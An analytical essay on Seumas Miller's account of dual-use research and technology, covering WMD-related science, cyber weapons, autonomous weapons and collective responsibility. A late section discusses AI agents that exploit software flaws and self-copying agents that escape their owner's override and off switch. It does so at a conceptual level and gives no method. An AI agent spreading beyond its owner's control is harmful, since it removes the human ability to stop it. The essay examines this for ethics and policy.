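# Seumas Miller's Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction

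## The book and its definition of dual use

*Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) is a 122-page book by the philosopher Seumas Miller, who at the time held posts at Charles Sturt University in Australia, Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and the University of Oxford. It is about research and technology that people can use to do great good or great harm. Miller's opening example is nuclear technology, which can supply cheap electricity to populations with no obvious alternative but also made possible the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Knowledge of the technology seems good or bad depending on which use one considers. Miller asks whether we ought to limit scientific research or the development of technology and, if so, which research, how and to what extent.

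Chapters 2 to 4 are theoretical. They define dual use, analyse collective knowledge and collective ignorance (a state in which a group lacks some knowledge, which Miller thinks is sometimes desirable), and present a theory of collective responsibility. Chapters 5 to 8 cover the chemical industry, the nuclear industry, cyber-technology and the biological sciences. Miller wrote the chemical chapter with Jonas Feltes and the nuclear chapter with Behnam Taebi, both of Delft, and the cyber chapter with Terry Bossomaier of Charles Sturt. He tells readers uninterested in theory that they may skip the theoretical chapters, though the applied chapters depend on them, especially on the definition of dual use. Much of the material comes from work Miller published between 2000 and 2017.

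### Where the term comes from

Weapons of mass destruction (WMDs) are usually understood to be chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Miller also includes cyber weapons. The phrase "dual use" developed in connection with such weapons. Forge (2009) pointed out in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* that by 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment was applying it to technologies and products that go into WMDs but also have legitimate applications.

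The worry later moved from technologies to research itself, as *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes. The turning point was a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015), the report introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial life-science research whose results someone could misuse. American policy now uses the term "dual-use research of concern". A federal advisory board, quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, defines this as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

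Much of the argument concerns gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) cites experiments that made avian influenza viruses more virulent or able to spread between mammals.

The philosophical debate developed around a 2007 article by Miller and the bioethicist Michael Selgelid. They had written it for the Australian government, and it came out the following year as the book *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*. They started from the premise that the same research can sometimes serve both good and harmful purposes, and concluded that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for misuse is great.

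Miller's 2013 chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Brian Rappert and Selgelid, describes two cases that recur in this literature. In Australia, scientists trying to control mouse plagues by making the mice infertile altered the mousepox virus and produced a highly virulent strain. The fear was that terrorists could use the same method to make a smallpox virus that existing vaccines would not stop. Later, scientists in the United States and the Netherlands created a highly transmissible strain of the H5N1 bird flu virus in experiments on ferrets, which are a good model for its effects on humans.

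### The three preliminary definitions

Miller rejects defining dual use as anything that can do both good and harm, because almost everything would qualify. Even machetes would, since farmers work with them and killers used them in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts the broad definition and treats all research as dual use, as part of a case for seeing science as a social system. That view of science may be sound, but such a broad definition is of little help in identifying research that might need limits.

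Miller then lists three definitions familiar from the literature and warns that any choice among them will be partly a stipulation. Research or technology is dual use if it can serve both:

1. military and civilian purposes;
2. beneficial and harmful purposes, where the harm comes about by means of WMDs;
3. beneficial and harmful purposes, where either the harm involves weapons, usually WMDs, or somebody aims at large-scale harm with or without a weapon.

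The military/civilian definition is the oldest, and it survives in law. As Hähnel (2024) notes in *Conceptualizing dual use*, the European Union's export-control regulation still defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. Miller objects that the distinction between military and civilian purposes does not match the one between good and harmful purposes. He imagines a vaccine supplier that releases a pathogen so that the sick will buy its vaccine. The supplier's purpose is commercial but plainly harmful. He also imagines military scientists who turn a pathogen into an aerosol because they know that an enemy plans to attack with one and they want to prepare protection. Their purpose is military and, in a justified war, good. However, Miller thinks that such protective research would probably yield results that could help someone develop and deliver biological weapons.

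Miller thinks that defining dual use by WMDs alone is too narrow because it leaves out gain-of-function research, which could lead to a pandemic without anybody having weaponised the pathogen and without any military purpose. This argument depends on a strict sense of "weapon", which Miller gives in a footnote. A brick is a weapon merely because somebody hits a person with it, whereas the agent in a bioweapon has first been weaponised. If a virus that somebody released in a crowd without weaponising it counted as a weapon in the way the brick does, gain-of-function research would fit the WMD definition.

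Miller favours the definition that covers large-scale harm with or without weapons. This does not clearly exclude machetes, which killers in Rwanda used as weapons to do harm on an enormous scale, and which arguably also have large benefits for farming. But Miller calls the definition preliminary and says it needs further unpacking.

### The four conditions of 2024

A fuller version appears in Miller and Bossomaier's *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility* (2024), which reworks some material from the cyber chapter of the earlier book. They apply the term only to new and emerging science or technology, and they set four conditions:

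1. People can use it for significant benefit on a large scale and for serious harm on a large scale. The harm may come through a weaponised version. If it comes without a weapon, it must involve serious violations of moral rights.
2. A single act of using the technology can cause the harm. Many acts that only add up to great harm do not count.
3. The original researchers or developers intend a beneficial outcome.
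4. Those researchers could typically have foreseen the harmful outcome, actual or potential. If it comes about, later users either intend it or are culpably negligent.

The requirement that a single act cause the harm ultimately excludes the machete, since the Rwandan killings took a very large number of separate acts. In 2013 Miller dealt with such cases differently. He argued that a baseball bat is not dual use because people have hit each other with solid objects since time immemorial, whereas the first explosives gave them a new means of harming. The 2024 definition partly keeps this idea by restricting dual use to new and emerging technology. A drawback of the single-act condition is that it also excludes technologies that do their damage gradually over millions of uses, however great the total harm. Miller and Bossomaier call their definition "somewhat stipulative", and this exclusion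 is an example of that.

They illustrate harm without weapons with the example of a man who pours a pesticide into a city's water supply to kill its residents. The pesticide has good uses and nobody built it as a weapon, yet the research behind it might well count as dual use. The condition about moral rights and the explicit reference to foresight are both new compared with the three definitions of 2018. The reference to foresight ties the definition to what one can reasonably expect a researcher to know.

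The mention of negligence is a more awkward addition. In 2013 Miller had said that accidents, even on the scale of Chernobyl, are not dual use because they involve no "secondary evil user". In his 2024 wording, a careless later user is enough, provided that the technology could also serve someone who means harm. This change matters for gain-of-function research, where much of the present worry is about laboratory leaks. Imperiale and Casadevall observed in 2015 that the debate had largely shifted from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. A concept of dual use that excludes accidents therefore covers only part of the concern about this research. The 2024 wording covers more of it, but still excludes the original researchers' own accidents because it refers to secondary users.

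### Why weapons programmes do not count

A chemical weapons programme is not dual use in Miller's sense, even if a state wants the weapons purely for defence, because people design weapons in the first instance to cause harm. Miller and Feltes give this reason in the book's chapter on the chemical industry. In the terms of the 2013 chapter, dual use requires a primary user who creates something for a good purpose, such as a method of spraying crops with fine droplets, and a secondary user who uses it for a bad one, such as spreading poison gas. A weapon does not meet this requirement because its primary use is the harmful one.

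The 2024 conditions are less secure on this point than the older account. A chemist who builds a deterrent may sincerely intend a beneficial outcome, that nobody attacks. The condition about beneficial intentions excludes this chemist only if it considers what the product is for and ignores what the chemist hopes to achieve with it. Miller made that distinction explicit in 2013, when he wrote that guns are designed to harm even if the harm is ultimately for the good.

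Miller and Feltes allow that some research on chemical weapons might qualify as dual use. Scientists could study how the weapons work only to design protective clothing against an enemy's attack. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend on intentions that outsiders find hard to check. Two laboratories might run the same tests on the same nerve agent, and only their purposes would separate dual-use research from a weapons programme. Weapons programmes fall outside the category, but Miller still holds the scientists who work in them responsible for the weapons that result.

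### The No Means to Harm principle

To get from the definition to what people should do, Miller relies on the No Means to Harm principle, which he stated in the 2013 chapter and discusses in a section of the 2018 book. The principle is that one should not foreseeably give other people the means to intentionally do great harm, whether or not one wishes to help them. It assumes that the means really would enable great harm and that the recipients will do such harm if they get the chance. Miller derives it from the more basic rule "do no harm". He does not regard it as absolute. For example, he thinks it is permissible to give guns to the police so that they can defend themselves and others.

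The assumption that the recipients will do harm, given the chance, is hard to apply to published research. A scientist who publishes a paper seldom knows who will read it or what the readers will do. Miller grants that applying the principle often requires judgement, largely because future harms are uncertain.

Suzanne Uniacke, another contributor to the 2013 volume, gives the principle some independent support. In her view, people are accountable for another person's wrongdoing if they can reasonably foresee it and they provide the means or opportunity. She notes that discussions of dual use tend to focus on foresight and probability and neglect the role of supplying the means. Someone who has enabled a harm also has a stronger obligation than a bystander to try to prevent it.

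### What dilemma, and for whom?

Miller concedes that most dual-use cases are not strict dilemmas, in which two options are equally bad. There may be three or more options, and one may be clearly preferable. The cases are hard because each option has a significant moral drawback. In the bird flu case, much depends on whether the research would help to develop vaccines. Its defenders said it would, and its critics said this was unlikely. If the critics are right, Miller argues, the justification for doing the research fails and the dilemma largely disappears.

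Michael Smithson, also writing in the 2013 volume, presses the point with game theory. When one scientist decides whether to do a piece of research that others might exploit, he says, the choice is a trade-off between benefits and risks. It becomes a social dilemma only when several parties' decisions affect one another. Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to destroy their stocks of smallpox. Let *R* be a country's payoff if both destroy them and *P* its payoff if both keep them. Let *T* be its payoff if it keeps its stock while the other destroys, and *S* its payoff if it destroys while the other keeps. There is a social dilemma when

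*R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*.

The first three inequalities mean that joint destruction is the best result overall. The last part means that parties are tempted to depart from it through greed (*T* > *R*, meaning it is better to be the only one with smallpox) or fear (*P* > *S*, meaning it is worse to be the only one without it). The distinction matters in practice because better information about risks may be enough to settle a trade-off, while a social dilemma requires some way to change or coordinate what several parties do.

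Miller thinks several parties face the dual-use dilemma. It is "an ethical dilemma for the researcher", as he and Selgelid wrote in 2007, because the researcher must consider what malevolent outsiders might do. Those who fund, house or govern research face it too, and Miller's 2013 chapter lists governments, the community at large, universities, commercial firms and international bodies such as the United Nations. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, similarly assigns the problem to scientists and to anyone else who can influence the creation or spread of knowledge. *Consent and its discontents* (2025) adds regulators, and points to UK Biobank, a large store of health data, which can intervene when researchers apply for access.

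A case from 2005 suggests that they are right to look beyond the researcher. Two researchers had written a mathematical model of how terrorists might contaminate the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. As Resnik (2008) recounts in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. The editors met the officials to hear their concerns, but published the article because they judged that it would help health agencies prevent or limit an attack. After the researchers had made their choice, the government still had to decide whether to object, and the editors whether to give way.

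### Rival definitions

Resnik told the story while criticizing Miller and Selgelid's article, which he thought highly of, for failing to define its most important term. He argued that a good definition must be neither too narrow nor too broad. Regulators who look only at a list of dangerous microbes and chemicals will miss cases like the milk paper, which involved no work with either. If they use too broad a definition, they will burden harmless science with unnecessary rules. Resnik did not offer a definition of his own, but he questioned two terms in the federal definition of dual-use research of concern. Does "reasonably anticipated" mean a 5 per cent chance of misuse, or 10 per cent? Does a "threat" begin with one death, a hundred deaths, or a million dollars of damage?

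Miller's four conditions of 2024 answer the complaint that he had no definition, but their thresholds are imprecise. Resnik's questions also apply to "large-scale" and "reasonably foreseeable", and the federal board's later wording, which refers to a "significant" threat, is no more exact. Miller could fairly reply that no definition of this kind will contain a figure and that somebody must judge each case, though a regulator would still need to set a figure.

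Forge took up Resnik's challenge a year later. He says that research, technologies and artefacts can all be dual use. Artefacts include materials such as ammonium nitrate, which is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of bombs. He defines an item as dual use if weapons were not its primary purpose and there is either a high enough risk that somebody can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that somebody can use it in an improvised one. What counts as dual use can therefore change with time and place. Forge contrasts Northern Ireland, where car bombs were still a threat, though less of one than ten years before, with Iceland, where he assumes there was no such threat. He also says that scissors are dual use between the airport security screen and the exit from baggage claim.

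This helps anyone deciding where to focus controls, because it directs attention to people who are able and willing to do harm. Miller's conditions are mostly about what a technology can do. He could reply that the definition need not mention malevolent users, because his account deals with them later, through the No Means to Harm principle. That reply is stronger for knowledge than for fertiliser. Forge himself says that once people know how to make a weapon, that knowledge is permanent, so a researcher cannot rely on current threats as a guide. The two also disagree about scale, since Forge would include materials for fairly small bombs, and about whether weapons innovation is always bad. Forge assumes that it is, even for national defence. He does not argue for this assumption in this note but says he has defended it elsewhere. Miller can exclude weapons research from dual use without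 taking so strong a view.

Hähnel thinks that whether an item is dual use depends on the social relations in which people exchange it, as well as on its properties and its users' intentions. In his view, an item can become dual use only if it lends itself to both good and bad results and someone it was not meant for intends to misuse it. He proposes to classify risks by whether they are direct or indirect, who the misuser is and who would suffer. Large language models are his main example of an indirect risk, because they could help people find or create other dangerous technologies.

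Hähnel also objects to a measure of danger that Miller and Selgelid proposed in 2008, which *Dual-use decision making* quotes as the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its disvalue. Hähnel says such calculations are impossible where the assessment depends on context, above all for indirect risks. Smithson's work partly supports him. In one of its examples, the choice between regulating research and leaving it alone depends on whether the odds of misuse are longer or shorter than 10 to 1. If experts can say only that the odds are between 5 and 50 to 1, the calculation can't settle the choice.

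Miller's later definition does not depend on that calculation, so the objection applies more to his method of weighing risks than to his concept. He seems to have the stronger argument about the concept. Scientists have to decide whether to begin or publish work before any misuser has appeared, so a test that depends on someone's bad intention would come too late to help them. Hähnel's attention to relationships is more useful later, when an institution must decide who may have access to what.

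Forge later reviewed Miller's book for the journal *Metascience*, in *Science and technology as a mixed blessing* (2019). The publisher's extract contains only praise. Forge calls the book "by far the best work I have read on dual use" and recommends it "without reservation". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so the extract is poor evidence of whether he still preferred his own definition.

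## Computer viruses, autonomous weapons and AI models

Cyber-technology is a hard case for Miller's definition because computers, networks and programs handle information, and information alone injures nobody, unlike a nerve agent or a pathogen. Miller begins Chapter 7 of his 2018 book with this "epistemic" character of the technology, meaning its connection to knowledge and belief. The 2024 version is the first to have separate sections on blockchain and facial recognition.

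In that version, Miller and Bossomaier say that the harm in dual use cannot be merely epistemic, like having a false belief. People who drink a toxic liquid because they do not know what it is may die as a result, but death is not an epistemic harm. Miller and Bossomaier therefore have to explain how something that only handles information can be part of a weapon.

### Two attacks by truck

They do this with two imagined attacks. In one, a terrorist hacks into a truck's computer and steers the truck into a crowd. In the other, a terrorist writes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm searches for trucks connected to the internet and steers those it infects into a crowd.

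The weapon in both attacks is a truck, and both depend on the internet and on computers that control machinery, which Miller and Bossomaier call enabling technologies. The hacker personally selects and controls the truck from a distance, whereas the worm selects and controls the trucks, and picks the victims, without its author. Miller and Bossomaier therefore call the worm "conceptually integral in a strong sense" to the weapons. They explain this phrase only through the example, but it roughly means that a description of the weapon in the worm attack would be incomplete without the software, which isn't true of the truck the hacker uses.

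Miller and Bossomaier complicate the contrast in a footnote, where they credit Scott Vella with pointing out that the hacker also needs a tool to exploit a flaw in the truck's code. Software testers use the same tools to find such flaws so that engineers can fix them. The tools are beneficial, their makers intend them for testing, criminals will predictably misuse them, and they make large-scale attacks possible, for example on power grids. Miller and Bossomaier conclude that the tools are both dual use and conceptually integral to the weapon.

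The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not fit the truck example, because a person uses the tool and chooses the truck. If the tool is still integral, software can pass the test without selecting anything. The reasons in the footnote are the four conditions of the definition, and a technology could meet those without being part of any weapon. It would be simpler to say that the tools are dual use because they meet the conditions, and that selecting targets is only the clearest way for software to be part of a weapon.

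### The verdicts

Miller and Bossomaier count computer viruses as dual use. They compare viruses to pathogens and define them as self-replicating programs that install themselves, not necessarily with the user's consent. The underlying technology is very beneficial because it allows people to build software agents that collect, transmit and encrypt information. People can also use it to attack the controller of a physical device and so cause widespread destruction of lives, costly infrastructure or even a stock market. Their main example is Stuxnet, malware that disabled the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. They think somebody could easily have used it as a WMD, though probably not now that cyber-security has improved.

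Stuxnet is a poor example of dual use because its makers designed it to do damage, so it resembles a weapons programme. It better supports the claim that people can weaponise self-replicating programs, and Miller and Bossomaier limit their verdict to viruses considered as such programs.

Miller and Bossomaier also consider autonomous robots dual use, whether or not a human controls each action. Robots work on assembly lines and defuse bombs, but people can arm them, even with chemical or nuclear devices, and an armed robot is conceptually integral to its weapon. The truck example is also a problem for this view, because a drone that fires only when its operator decides is much like the hacked truck. In both cases, a human selects the target and a computer carries out the order. Miller and Bossomaier say computer autonomy is part of what makes the technology integral. The other part seems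 to be that a computer drives the weapon, which is equally true of the truck.

They do not count the internet as dual use, even though its destruction would cause great suffering, because it would then be the target and not the weapon. They also exclude it because, when it is used to do harm, it is usually a couple of steps away from the device that does the harm, though they admit that excluding it for this reason is essentially a stipulation. They accept that a nuclear power station may not be dual use either, if its by-products need further enrichment before anyone can use them in a bomb.

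Social media and big data fail for a similar reason. Terrorists use social media to recruit people and circulate bomb-making manuals, and authoritarian governments analyse data about their citizens, but killing or imprisoning anyone takes further acts. Cyber-espionage technology also fails, because the danger lies in what the thief later does with the stolen knowledge.

Encryption is the most contestable case. Online commerce depends on it, but criminals also use it in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. Miller and Bossomaier imagine an attack on a hospital's records, after which a nurse who cannot read the correct dose gives a patient the wrong one and the patient dies. They argue that the encryption is integral to the violation of data rights but not to the death, because the nurse's act comes in between. They conclude that encryption is not dual use, although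 they hold the attacker, not the nurse, morally responsible for the death. This contradicts an earlier passage in the same chapter, where they give encryption in ransomware as an example of a dual-use technology that people can use as a weapon.

Miller and Bossomaier reach the same conclusion about blockchain, the shared and encrypted record-keeping behind cryptocurrencies, as they do about encryption. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has urged regulators to shut cryptocurrencies down because they hide illicit dealings and undermine the financial system. Miller and Bossomaier accept that some uses may deserve prohibition but regard the harm as indirect.

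They are undecided about whether facial recognition is dual use. A single piece of equipment mainly violates privacy, which may not be a serious enough harm. A society-wide surveillance system that tracks people for years might do enough harm, and they suggest that the whole system could count as dual use even if its components do not. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a single act cause the harm. They compare the separate pieces of equipment to hand-held weapons that many people use in a coordinated way. If coordination can turn many small acts into one system, an organised massacre with machetes might qualify as well.

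The classification is meant to guide regulation. Other things being equal, Miller and Bossomaier want stricter rules for dual-use technologies that people can weaponise than for encryption. Yet cryptography was the first information technology that states regulated as dual use, because of its military value, according to Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) in *Creative Uses of IT*. It still falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states on export controls for arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members extended it to software for breaking into computers, and security companies complained that vague definitions could hamper research on security tools. Their complaint concerns the overlap between attack and testing that Vella pointed out.

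### Does an intervening act matter?

The argument for excluding encryption would also exclude gain-of-function research, which is Miller's main reason for not defining dual use by WMDs alone. A paper that explains how to make bird flu spread between mammals harms nobody until someone reads it, makes the virus and releases it. More human acts separate the paper from the deaths than separate the ransomware from the hospital patient. The acts in the virology case are also deliberate wrongs, and people usually think that a later deliberate wrong weakens the link between an earlier act and the harm more than a nurse's innocent mistake does.

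Miller and Bossomaier could reply that research counts as dual use because of what it enables people to make. On this view, one should measure only the distance from the virus to the deaths, not the distance from the paper to the virus. This fits their example of the poisoned water supply, where the research behind the pesticide counts as dual use because the pesticide does. But the same reasoning would apply to a bomb-making manual on social media, which also enables people to make a weapon.

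In another footnote they concede that there is "a degree of vagueness" about how far a technology may be from the harm. This vagueness affects how cases are classified. In the introduction to the 2018 book, Miller mentions viruses that could put lives at risk by disabling hospital life-support systems. In that case, no nurse's action comes between the virus and the harm. Two attacks on the same hospital would therefore count differently, depending on whether a patient died because a machine stopped or because staff had to guess a dose.

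How specific a technology is to the harm explains most of the verdicts better. Instructions for making a virus more transmissible explain how to produce one dangerous thing, whereas the internet and encryption help with nearly everything people do, lawful or not.

Herbert Lin's view is similar. According to Riebe and colleagues, Lin (2016) argued that information technology is not dual use in the way physics, biology and chemistry are, because information and communication are general-purpose and do no direct harm. Riebe and colleagues add that American law defines WMDs by toxic chemicals, disease organisms and radiation, which leaves out the cyber weapons that Miller includes.

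Lin seems right about networks and encryption, and Miller and Bossomaier largely agree with him there. His view is less convincing for malware written to wreck a particular kind of machine. Lin's chapter on information technology appears in a volume that ends with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, which rank nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, followed by biology and then information technology. But a technology can be hard to govern and still be dual use.

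### Who is responsible for an autonomous weapon?

Miller and Bossomaier want to prohibit outright one form of dual-use cyber-technology, weapons that no human can stop. They use a common distinction between three kinds of weapon. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot fire until an operator decides to fire it. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself, but the operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is programmed and active. Miller and Bossomaier call only this third kind autonomous.

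Miller and Bossomaier deny some people's claim that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for the killing. They compare the weapons to a villain's trained killer dogs. The villain gives the dogs a victim's scent and orders them to kill. They chase and kill the victim deep in a forest, where the villain can no longer call them off. The villain, not the dogs, is guilty of murder. He would also be responsible if the scent belonged to a whole class of people and the dogs killed one of them.

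Similarly, they argue, removing the override from a weapon does not make it capable of moral responsibility. Existing robots do not choose their ultimate ends or recognise moral properties. At best they follow substitutes for moral rules, such as not firing at people without weapons or a certain uniform. A robot following such a rule could kill a civilian who wears camouflage and carries a gun for protection, and spare a terrorist with a bomb under her dress. Responsibility therefore stays with the designers, intelligence staff, commanders and operators, who in Miller's theory hold it jointly.

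The best-known opposing argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. According to *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (Robillard 2025), Sparrow argues that waging war requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause, and that we cannot justly hold either the programmer or the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Miller agrees that using them is wrong but denies that they create a gap in responsibility.

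The dog analogy does not fully answer Sparrow, because the villain in it wants his victim dead. The difficult case is a weapon that learns from experience and kills civilians whom nobody meant to kill. Miller (2025) discusses this case in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. He says that politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result, and that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share the responsibility. This is persuasive for reckless deployments but weaker where people took every reasonable precaution. A defender of Sparrow could also say that being responsible for running a risk is not the same as being responsible for a particular killing.

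In that policy note, from April 2025, Miller says there is no moral responsibility gap, though there may be a legal one. In an article from that October, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) says only that there is "arguably" none. He adds that institutions can close so-called gaps by redesigning military roles, which may create new moral responsibilities. If such a redesign is needed, Sparrow was right that something was missing, even if institutions can supply it.

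### The case for a ban

In their 2024 book, Miller and Bossomaier argue for prohibiting autonomous weapons that lack a human override because there is never a good reason to leave one out. They consider an attack by clearly identifiable enemy aircraft that leaves no time for separate decisions, and an enemy submarine in open Arctic waters with no civilians nearby. Even then, they say, one's own side might have captured the craft, and a human with an override could prevent the mistake. They also reject the argument that robots fight better because they have no emotions, replying that soldiers can learn to control stress and that caring about civilians is part of moral judgement.

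They call deploying a weapon without an override an abnegation of responsibility. This seems to conflict with their earlier argument that responsibility never disappears, but the two claims are compatible if they mean that the people who gave up control are still to blame for the result and were wrong to give it up.

Others accept the point about responsibility but not the ban. Wood (2024) thinks that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for what follows. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, resists the demand that nobody ever deploy these systems fully autonomously. He argues that people can control the systems and remain responsible for their use if the systems extend the will of their users. Also, an operator can override a distant drone only while the communication link works, and the enemy may jam it. This is a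 practical reason for doing without an override, and Miller's naval examples do not show it.

Miller's recent work has turned to the conditions under which militaries may use AI. He wrote the April note as a member of the expert group advising the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government set up. Charles Sturt University's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World* (2025) credits him with helping to shape the commission's report. However, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) states that only the chair and commissioners are responsible for its views, so those views cannot be assumed to be Miller's.

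In the April note, Miller treats control as a matter of degree. Whether a loss of control is acceptable depends on such things as the size of the explosive charge, the weapon's range, how near civilians are and what is at stake. He thinks a weapon with a small charge might well be justified for a country facing a threat to its existence, as Ukraine arguably is, but that deploying a nuclear-armed one would be unconscionable.

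The October article keeps the ban on weapons with nobody in or on the loop, and describes three situations in which a human on the loop may be enough:

- The operator has the time and information to judge every target.
- There are too many attackers for that, but the operator can stop the whole response, and no separate judgement about each attacker is morally required.
- There is a single attacker and no time for an informed judgement. Civilians nearby may die, but far more will die if the attacker gets through.

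Miller acknowledges an acute moral dilemma in the case of the single attacker and says that using the weapon could be justified. In that case, the operator is physically able to press the switch but cannot know whether to press it. This seems little different from having no human on the loop, so the ban is narrower than it sounds.

### Chatbots and AI agents

Miller and Bossomaier's 2024 chapter does not assess AI models that write text or carry out tasks, so any verdict on them is an extrapolation. International controls offer little guidance because, according to Riebe and colleagues, the Wassenaar Arrangement does not yet cover AI.

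By the reasoning that Miller and Bossomaier apply to bomb-making manuals on social media, a chatbot that explains to a user how to make a pathogen more dangerous is not dual use, however dangerous its answers are. Its developers intend its large benefits and can foresee the misuse, but the user must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work, select a victim and release the pathogen.

This result is hard to defend if a scientific paper with the same instructions is dual use. Judging by specificity is more sensible. A chatbot is general-purpose, as Lin says of information technology, but it can produce instructions as specific as those in the paper. One could then treat its ability to give such instructions as dual use without treating chatbots in general as dual use. Hähnel's category of indirect risk also allows for this. The chatbot would still not be conceptually integral to the weapon,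 so restricting its release would need a justification other than Miller and Bossomaier's argument about weaponisation.

An AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws on its own is much closer to the worm. It can choose which machines to attack and how, and if those machines control trucks or power grids, the agent is integral to the weapon in the strong sense. A single instruction might start a large attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws. Since Miller and Bossomaier already count testing tools that a human operates as dual use, they would have little reason to exclude an agent that also does the tester's work.

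Some uses of the agent would not meet the definition by themselves. Stealing documents would be excluded, as cyber-espionage is, and the doubtful argument about the nurse would apply to encrypting hospital records. But the definition depends on what people can do with a technology, so an agent that could attack physical systems would qualify even if most of its users never used it that way.

The guidelines at the end of the 2024 book extend their ban to "autonomous cyberweapons", so it would apply to some of these agents too. The guidelines also require an override and an off switch. An agent that runs on its owner's computers could meet this requirement, but one that copies itself onto other people's machines might not, because its owner could lose the ability to stop every copy. On Miller's account, the people who built and released it would still be responsible if they knew or should have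 known that this could happen.

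## The collective responsibility of scientists

Teams of scientists made the mousepox and bird flu viruses, and many people take part in designing, ordering and deploying an autonomous weapon. Miller therefore needs to explain how several people can be responsible for one result. He presents his theory in Chapter 4 of the 2018 book. He had set out its main ideas in his 2013 chapter in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, and Miller and Bossomaier apply them again in 2024.

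### Joint action and joint responsibility

In a joint action, several people each do something towards a goal they share, such as building a house or mapping the human genome. Miller calls the goal a collective end. Each participant has this end individually, though none of them can achieve it alone. In the 2013 chapter he gives further conditions:

- Each person's action contributes to the end, if only a little.
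- Each acts on condition that the others do their parts.
- Each has the end on condition that the others have it.
- They all correctly believe that they are pursuing this end together, and that the others believe so too.

Colleagues who are bored by the work can still share an end, because having an end is different from having a feeling or a desire. They can also be rivals, as when scientists in a university department compete for status through the research on which they cooperate.

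Miller distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. People have natural responsibility for what they do intentionally, for a reason and under their own control. They have institutional responsibility for the tasks of their role, whether or not they carry them out. For example, a laboratory assistant whose job includes cleaning the test tubes is responsible for cleaning them even if the assistant fails to do it. Either kind becomes moral responsibility, other things being equal, when the action or its foreseeable outcome is morally significant.

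Responsibility can also be forward-looking or backward-looking. An employee has a forward-looking responsibility to protect a password. An employee who writes the password on a note stuck to the keyboard has a backward-looking responsibility for failing to protect it.

Collective responsibility applies these ideas to joint action. Each participant is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the collective end. The group has no responsibility separate from theirs.

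### One research group

In a hypothetical example, four people study which mutations would let an animal virus spread between humans. The group leader plans the work, a virologist makes the mutants, an animal researcher tests them, and a data manager looks after the files. They want to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild and to keep the genetic sequences away from anybody who would misuse them.

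Keeping the sequences secure is a joint action in Miller's sense because all four people have to do their part. Encrypting the files would achieve little if one of the others posted them online. The data manager has an institutional responsibility to encrypt the backups because it is part of the job, and a moral responsibility because a leak could kill people. All four have a joint, forward-looking responsibility to prevent a leak.

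Suppose the data manager forgets to encrypt one backup and a thief copies it, although the animal researcher has followed every rule. According to Miller and Bossomaier, someone in the animal researcher's position still shares the collective moral responsibility for the failure, because they had the collective end. But it does not follow that the animal researcher is responsible for the data manager's lapse.

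This seems harsh, and it is unclear what the animal researcher is responsible for, if not the lapse. Miller wrote in 2013 that we should not blame people who have a good excuse, so sharing responsibility need not mean sharing blame. It might mean having to warn the authorities, help limit the damage and explain what happened, which nobody would demand of a stranger. The claim is plausible on that reading, but weaker than it sounds.

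If the data manager instead sold the backup, they are individually responsible for the failure and there may be no collective responsibility for it, because someone who knowingly defeats the group's aim does not share that aim. Miller and Bossomaier apply the same test to success. If nobody ever finds the unencrypted backup, a data manager who forgot to encrypt it shares the credit for keeping the virus secure, but one who skipped the encryption on purpose, knowing that the other precautions would be enough, does not. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on what each person was privately aiming at, which an investigator may find hard to establish.

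### From a team to an organisation

Miller extends the theory to large organisations by treating their work as layers of joint action. His 2013 example is an army in battle. A mortar squad destroys enemy guns, pilots provide air cover and infantry take the ground. Each of these is a joint action with its own collective end, and together they make up a larger joint action whose end is to defeat the enemy. The 2024 example is a cybersecurity department where one team gathers intelligence about threats, another responds to attacks and another repairs flaws.

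The four virus researchers could likewise be one team in an institute that prepares for pandemics, alongside teams that develop vaccines or guard the buildings. If the institute lets a dangerous virus escape, the members of several teams may be jointly responsible, even if they have never met.

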